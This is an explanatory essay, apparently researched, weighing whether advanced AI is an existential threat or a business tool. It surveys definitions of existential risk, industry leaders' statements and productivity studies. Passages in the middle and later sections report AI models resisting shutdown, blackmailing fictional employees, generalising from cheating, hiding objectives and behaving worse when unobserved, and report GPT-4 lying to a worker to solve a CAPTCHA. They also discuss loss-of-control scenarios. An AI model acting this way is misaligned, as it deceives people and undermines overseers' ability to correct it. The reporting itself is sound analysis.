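# Has advanced AI become an existential threat rather than a business tool? The evidence and how industry leaders describe it

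## What "existential threat" and "business tool" mean

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) sell it to other businesses as software for writing, programming and research. Leaders of these companies also warn that it could lead to human extinction. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) included both descriptions in a single sentence, which called Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and reported his warning that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage.

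By October, both descriptions appeared in the same legal document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic promises to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Inside, it tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a line highlighted in *Fortune* by *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. Length is a poor measure of danger, though. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026)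 counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm that is not seen as an existential threat.

Whether AI has become an existential threat rather than a business tool depends a good deal on what those terms mean. People use "existential" for disasters of at least three sizes.

### The original meaning of existential risk

The term "existential threat" comes from philosophy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they hurt each one. A danger can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find a way to cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. Only a danger that is both global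 and terminal counts as existential. That excludes a genocide, which is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer, which people can live through.

That is a very high standard. Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because he thought humanity could eventually recover from them.

The definition is also wider than extinction, because a permanent loss of potential counts even when people survive. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put this more plainly in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). An existential risk is one that threatens such destruction. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists Ord's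 three routes to catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would qualify, even if it killed no one. So an estimate of existential risk from AI covers more than the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and should be the larger number.

AI was on Bostrom's list from the start. In one of his 2002 scenarios, people build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, and give it a badly chosen goal. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it does the job it was built for by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, which kills the person who asked.

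### Ireland's hospitals and a haulage firm

People also use "existential" for a danger to a state, or to systems that a state cannot do without. Ireland experienced something of this danger on 14 May 2021, when criminals set off ransomware inside the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. Ransomware encrypts an organization's files, and the attackers demand money for the key needed to open them. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE commissioned from PwC, traced the break-in to a malicious spreadsheet that one employee had opened eight weeks earlier. The HSE did not investigate several alerts that had detected the intruders before the attack.

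To contain the damage, the HSE switched off all its computer systems nationwide, and doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), an audit by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that radiation treatment stopped at five centres. Fully recovering the servers took until 21 September, even though the attackers released a working key within a week. The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, and the HSE estimated that the security improvements it needed would cost almost €657 million over seven years. The health service recovered, and in Bostrom's scheme all of this harm is local and endurable.

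In its narrowest sense, which is the most common in business writing, an "existential threat" is a danger to the survival of one firm. KNP Logistics was a British haulage group whose best-known company, Knights of Old, dated from 1865. Ransomware hit the group in June 2023, and it became insolvent that September, with about 730 redundancies. In The Record's *UK logistics firm blames ransomware attack for insolvency, 730 redundancies*, Alexander Martin called this a rare public example of the "existential threat" that ransomware can pose to businesses. The security vendor Halcyon used the phrase as a headline in *Existential Threat* (2023).

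Even KNP's collapse was less simple than the headlines suggest. The company was already struggling, and its administrators blamed difficult market conditions as well as the attack, which had made it harder to raise money. The BBC's *Weak password allowed hackers to sink a 158-year-old company* leaves the earlier struggles and market conditions out of its title.

These cases differ in kind. A thousand bankrupt hauliers would mean a terrible recession, but humanity would recover. The Irish attack also did not depend on advanced AI, since PwC found that the attackers used relatively well-known techniques and software. Someone who hears that AI is an "existential threat" and pictures KNP's collapse has understood a very different claim from someone who pictures the solar system turned into a calculator.

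### Models, agents and control

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task. In Anthropic's research on how people divide work with Claude, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

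*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. *Misuse* means that the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful. Even a more obedient model can be misused, and vetting customers does not address misalignment.

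A misaligned model that its operators can still switch off is a defective product. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Anthropic has described one way this could happen, through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. Faults that are rare and survivable today could compound from one generation of models to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. The company also allowed that a capable and well-aligned model might choose to halt its own development.

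*Framing* is the choice of how to present something, which affects which questions about it seem to matter. People ask about price and reliability when Claude is presented as office software, and they ask who can stop it when it is presented as a possible danger. Anthropic's prospectus drew two very different readings. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company going public had made. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a newsletter writer who takes extinction from AI seriously, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Both seem right, because the language is extreme for Wall Street but mild for people who think their product might kill everyone. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement, which is possible because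 a frame can be accurate and still suit the person who chose it.

### One ability, two uses

The word "tool" suggests something that does nothing until a person uses it. That describes a spreadsheet program better than an AI agent, which customers buy so that nobody has to supervise it.

The ability to work unsupervised for hours can make AI both useful to a business and dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents ran an open-ended AI safety research project from start to finish. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings on a common forum and tried again. Any company with a research department would want that ability, but a group of agents with a harmful goal could use the same skills in planning, testing and coordinating. Skill at finding software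 flaws can also be used for good or harm, which is why Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, its line of models that excel at it.

Anthropic's engineering department is another case. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its products, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. Here Claude is a productivity tool, but the prospectus also describes the arrangement as a risk. Because the models write so much of the code and do a growing share of the research, including safety research, misaligned behavior could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models".

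AI could be both a business tool and an existential threat, so the "rather than" in the question is misleading. Commercial success does not show that AI is harmless. If anything, it lends some support to the threat claim, since a system that can do a skilled worker's job has abilities worth worrying about. That support is limited because a model that processes invoices very well may still be useless to a terrorist.

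### What each claim must show

Showing that AI is a valuable business tool requires measuring how much it raises output or profit compared with what would have happened without it. Sales figures show only that buyers expect a gain. The gain itself is hard to measure, as Anthropic's figures on its own staff illustrate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. That lower figure still relies on employees estimating their own performance with their employer's product. Finished products, error rates and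 profits would be better evidence.

The threat claim needs more parts, and it fails if one of them is missing:

- **A dangerous ability.** Tests or real incidents have to show that the system can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into well-defended networks or giving real help with a biological weapon. General cleverness is not enough.
- **A way for the ability to be used or go wrong.** This can be misuse or misalignment. Attempts at misuse certainly happen: in September 2026, as Ortutay noted, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.
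- **Safeguards that fail.** A blocked attempt shows a safeguard working, and leaves open how many attempts got through. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If so, a clean test result is worth less than it used to be.

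Anthropic has warned investors that advanced AI poses existential risks if developers build and run it without enough safeguards and oversight, and particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

Even all of these together do not make a risk existential. The attackers who hit the Irish health service were capable, got in through one employee's inbox and set off alerts that nobody investigated, but Ireland recovered. Someone who claims that AI poses an existential risk also has to explain how the harm would reach everybody and why nobody could undo it.

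### "Could become" and "is now"

AI is already an existential risk in a weak sense. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever the best available knowledge leaves some probability of disaster, even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time. By this standard, AI is an existential risk if informed people cannot rule out an existential disaster.

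The claim that a model running today could cause such a catastrophe is much stronger than the claim that some later model could, and it requires evidence about existing models and safeguards. The claim about later models rests on trends and arguments, and a reader can accept it while rejecting the claim about today's models.

Most of what the industry has put in writing concerns the future. The passages on existential risk that reporters quoted from the prospectus use "could" and "may" and give no probability. US rules also require companies to disclose what might hurt their investors, so listing a danger is weak evidence that it is likely. Amodei was more specific in September 2026, warning, as Ortutay reported, that an AI able to direct many agents at once and use them to seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. The earliest date in that range is March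 2027. If the forecast comes true, AI will have a dangerous ability, but people will still have to find out whether anyone would use it that way and whether the safeguards would hold.

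## How AI leaders described the technology, 2014 to January 2026

Technology executives began warning the public about superhuman AI years before anyone could buy anything like it. On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet that day, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

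In October 2014 Elon Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that building it amounted to "summoning the demon", as reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He also wanted governments to start regulating it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. As evidence, he pointed people to two books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

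### Great companies in the meantime

In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, since it might simply need the resources they were using, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any ill. As evidence, he cited his student days in Stanford's AI lab, where programs often reached their goals in ways nobody had predicted. He also conceded that in 40 years the field had made little progress on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity.

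In June 2015 Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be "great companies" before then. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports him saying that if he were Barack Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety. That December he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI.

The first joint statement was much milder than what either man had said. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which never mentions extinction. The signatories wanted research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies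 existential risk, reports that more than 70 scientists and researchers signed at the start. They included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Musk signed too, and within days gave $10 million for the research, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed the letter. They later became two of the industry's best-known critics of talk about extinction. Neither had to change his mind, because the letter was broad enough that researchers could sign it whether they expected superintelligence to kill everyone or only wanted self-driving cars to be safe.

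In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### ChatGPT and the call for a pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, the company said the chatbot could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, but sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or gave harmful or biased answers. Altman wrote in December that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important. By February 2023 OpenAI was selling a $20 monthly subscription, and Microsoft had put the underlying technology into its search engine, Bing.

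OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. An open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree on one. They described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They worried about propaganda and jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

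Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May the institute counted 27,565. Musk signed, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not, although three DeepMind researchers appear among the prominent names. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Amodei later argued that a pause made little sense in 2023. The company heads who signed probably had less to lose, since none of them was then selling a rival to GPT-4. None of the leading labs announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

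### "A tool, not a creature"

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. His testimony, recorded in Justin Hendrix's rush *Transcript* (2023), is the clearest early case of one executive using both descriptions of AI at the same hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the continued existence of humanity. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

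Altman answered the part about jobs. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", that they had a great deal of control over it, and that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" only after Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic testifying beside him, pointed out that he still had not named his worst fear. He did not mention extinction in that reply. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* used "go quite wrong" in its headline.

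The two answers are compatible if the first concerns GPT-4 and the second concerns its successors, and Altman drew roughly that distinction in his opening statement. He said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had deployed so far "vastly outweigh the risks", then proposed that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with that proposal. "AI is just a tool", she told the senators, so Congress should regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. Her approach addresses misuse better than misalignment. Marcus described an early example of software built to act with less supervision, AutoGPT. He said that people had built it within weeks of GPT-4's release, and that it could write source code and had direct access to the internet.

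### Twenty-two words on extinction

Two weeks later Altman signed a far stronger statement, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the text was kept short because people who worried about the worst risks found it hard to say so, and a short text would let them see how many others agreed.

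The leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed this one, as Fortune (2023) noted that day, adding that the new text dropped the "contentious pause business altogether". They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Mostaque signed again. Other signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the start-up Inflection AI; Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign, as IT Brew (2023) pointed out, and The Decoder found nobody from Meta, Facebook's parent company, among the notable signatories. Nobody from Amazon or its AI partner Hugging Face had signed, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication for corporate technology managers.

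Signing this sentence was much easier for a company head than signing the pause letter, because it committed nobody to do anything and gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. It still mattered, because people running AI companies had now publicly agreed that extinction was a risk that deserved government attention. CIO Dive's readers got this news while businesses were rushing to adopt the same technology and large companies could raise their share prices by announcing an AI project.

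### What the 2023 warnings rested on

The 2023 warnings rested mostly on argument and extrapolation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems" and describes no incident involving an existing system. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

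The pause letter's footnotes cite twelve works for the claim that AI could pose profound risks to humanity. Four are books, including Bostrom's, and the rest include theoretical papers on why a capable system might seek power, a survey of harms from language models and a forecast of effects on jobs. Another is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about present-day harms from language models, and its authors objected within days to how the letter used their work. The footnotes cite press articles about Altman and Hassabis for the claim that leading labs acknowledge the risks. The only evidence about the abilities of the newest model, GPT-4, is OpenAI's technical report and a Microsoft paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

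OpenAI's report included one episode of the kind safety researchers feared. During testing by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The testers had set up the task and helped GPT-4 with it. In the same tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown without human help. Those are the abilities that matter for loss of control, so the result was reassuring on that risk.

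Marcus described actual harms to the senators. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a man's suicide. These cases are serious and were reasons to distrust chatbots in 2023, but there is no obvious way for such harms to scale up to human extinction.

The extrapolation came from what researchers call scaling laws. When developers train a model with more data and computing power, its performance improves by a fairly predictable amount. Amodei and several of his future co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document this pattern. In 2023, the trend gave reasonable grounds to expect much more capable systems within a few years. It did not show what those systems would try to do, so the claim that they might kill everyone still depended on the theoretical papers.

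Reasoning like this has some value because there are no past cases of human extinction to study, so some of the argument about it will always have to go beyond the data. But the signatories of May 2023 were making a claim about what AI could become, and the systems on sale that month provided little direct evidence for it.

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun's main objection was that the AI people feared did not exist. He told reporters in Paris in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous" and a projection of human nature onto machines. He argued that asking how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He said engineers would make such AI reliable as they built it, and would not build it if it turned out to be unsafe. That autumn he added that the debate was premature until someone had a design for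 a system that could learn as well as a cat.

He also doubts that intelligence brings any wish to dominate. Amodei attributes to him the view that a model trained to do what people ask has no more source of murderous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

The turbojet comparison was a good reply to the fear that GPT-4 was about to seize power. It works less well against the pause letter, whose signatories objected that the labs would sell AI systems before understanding how they worked. It also assumes that engineers will notice a fault while it is still small enough to fix.

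In response to the extinction statement, Ng wrote that week that the things he thought could wipe out large parts of humanity were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to each. He concluded that anyone who wanted humanity to last another thousand years should want AI to develop faster. This argument about the balance of risks would carry some weight even with a reader who thought AI was dangerous. But it depends on an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and Ng mostly treated the danger as too small to bother with. Both men also suspected that talk of extinction served the companies already in the lead, or drew attention from problems people had now.

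### The turn to opportunity, 2024 and 2025

AI executives changed their tone between late 2023 and early 2025. In November 2023 the British government hosted world leaders and company heads at an AI Safety Summit. Fifteen months later the French government called the successor event the AI Action Summit.

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away and that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He acknowledged that there would be downsides and focused mainly on the labor market. He presented superhuman machines as something to look forward to and did not mention extinction, although he had earlier called them probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

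Amodei followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what could go right. He imagined a century of progress in biology, neuroscience and economic development compressed into a decade. The essay's central image is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and works on tasks for days or weeks without help. Amodei said he wrote it because people needed "something inspiring to fight for". He never withdrew his warnings, but this was his best-known piece of writing for the next fifteen months.

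Political positions changed more than the executives' did. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the White House, revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and, with Altman, announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. In the same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning, and nearly everyone in Washington began to argue that the United States must not lose to China.

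The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Amodei, something of an exception among the company heads, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about security risks.

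Altman's position on regulation changed considerably. In 2023 he suggested that the government license powerful models. In May 2025, before a different Senate committee, he warned that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. The change may partly reflect two years in which hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, but by then he also had much more to lose from a slow regulator.

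Bostrom had used the word *superintelligence* to name a danger, but in the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used it as a selling point. He set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, offered researchers enormous pay packages to join, and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said. He claimed Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a position Amodei denied ever having taken. Huang argued that developers make a technology safe by working in the open, as medical researchers do, so that others can check the results. That is a reasonable point about safety testing, but openness does not help much with a model that is dangerous because anyone can obtain it. Huang also has a financial interest in the debate, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly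 everyone who trains AI models.

Opponents regrouped in October 2025 around the Future of Life Institute's new *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. In the preamble, the signatories welcome AI tools but want to stop superintelligence. That distinction is hard to draw in practice when the same companies train both.

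Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk did not. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had endorsed the extinction statement two years earlier, and Musk had signed the call for a pause. The extinction statement called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but a ban would have stopped work that their companies were raising money for. The 2025 statement had about 134,000 signatures by 2026.

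### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei wrote about the dangers again in an essay of about 20,000 words, published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

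Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the country of geniuses from his optimistic essay and looks at it as a national security adviser would. Suppose 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five things to worry about:

- **Autonomy.** The country might have goals of its own and the means to impose them. This is misalignment leading to loss of control.
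- **Misuse for destruction.** Terrorists or disturbed individuals could hire the geniuses, most worryingly to make biological weapons.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a rogue company could use them to dominate everyone else. He includes AI companies among the possible culprits, while admitting that this is awkward for the head of one to say.
- **Economic disruption.** Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
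- **Indirect effects.** Rapid change could destabilize societies in ways nobody has foreseen.

The first three could be existential in Bostrom's sense. Mass unemployment would be terrible but survivable, unless it left ordinary people with no leverage over their governments, an outcome Amodei also fears.

He writes that nothing in the essay should "communicate certainty or even likelihood". He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he thinks it mistakes a neat theory for proof. His own, looser argument is that training produces many strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of them will be persistent and destructive, and that a very capable model with the wrong ones could be catastrophic. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

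Unlike the 2023 statements, the essay cites observations of how models behave. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other major developers often did the same. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in settings where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the settings. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

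Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a user's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic responded with filters that account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models.

Critics have called the blackmail tests entrapment, since the researchers built a situation in which bad behavior was the obvious choice. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. His reply answers part of the criticism. The tests show that a model can act against its developers' wishes, which refutes the robot vacuum cleaner comparison, but they don't show how often this would happen outside a laboratory. In January 2026, most of the evidence still came from companies examining their own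 products.

Amodei thinks that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 opportunity was driving many political decisions. Meanwhile the technology kept improving, and he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) mentioned his dislike of "doomerism" near the top.

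He called the idea of halting AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because rival companies and authoritarian governments would carry on. He wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules only if stronger evidence emerged. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China so that democracies could develop AI a little more carefully.

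Huang made the opposite complaint that same month. He told a podcast that about 90% of the messaging around AI concerned the end of the world, and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. He may not have been far off about the headlines, and Amodei himself notes that the public was very concerned about AI. But Amodei had the better case about what governments were doing. California and New York had transparency laws, while federal policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures he was asking for.

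## What AI has done for businesses, 2023 to 2026

Huang objected mainly to the mood around AI. Two academics who, unlike Huang, don't sell chips argued more carefully that AI is a business technology like others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

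"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and predicts that AI will matter on that scale. It rejects the idea of AI as a separate species that decides its own future. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argues that people can do so without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

### Why adoption is slow

The argument begins with a distinction between four things that people lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider change in habits, organizations and laws that lets that use produce benefits. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give programming as an example. The language model came first, then code editors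 built on it, and then people made simple apps for themselves.

Some stages can move faster than others. Invention can be very fast where a machine can practice without hurting anyone. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people.

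Products also fail in ways that tests miss. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own checks. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from identifying cases that doctors already suspected.

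Even a good product takes time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The essay's main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required changes in hiring and training.

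Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does good or harm mostly when somebody deploys it, and much less when a laboratory trains it. This bears on existential risk because, if deployment is slow, people have time to notice faults, write rules and withdraw bad products. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals paperclips after being sent to fetch them as quickly as possible. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its license and fell behind.

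This argument is much better than LeCun's turbojet comparison because it holds even if AI becomes extremely capable. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that it would hold even if AI began improving itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them. One weak model does not support a theory about how long it takes to rebuild factories, and they wrote in the same guide that they found it strange that readers flocked to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people.

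### The early trials

The theory predicts modest gains at first, and early measurements fit that fairly well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced, group by group, an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Newer agents gained the most, while the best agents worked only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

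The first large trials with programmers tested autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code as someone types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given the tool completed 26% more tasks. The results were noisy, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

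In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The sample is small, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers whether AI has made them more productive.

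METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably gone. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR had little confidence in these estimates because many programmers would no longer do certain tasks without AI. They held back the tasks where AI would have helped them most, so the estimates are probably too low. Their refusal is also weak evidence that they found the tools useful.

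Results also differ on who benefits from AI. In customer support, beginners benefited. But according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, a study in *Science* of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers found that the productivity gains went to experienced developers, even though beginners used AI most. One plausible reason is that a support agent can see at once whether a suggested reply makes sense, while spotting bad code takes practice.

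### A company that ordered twice the output

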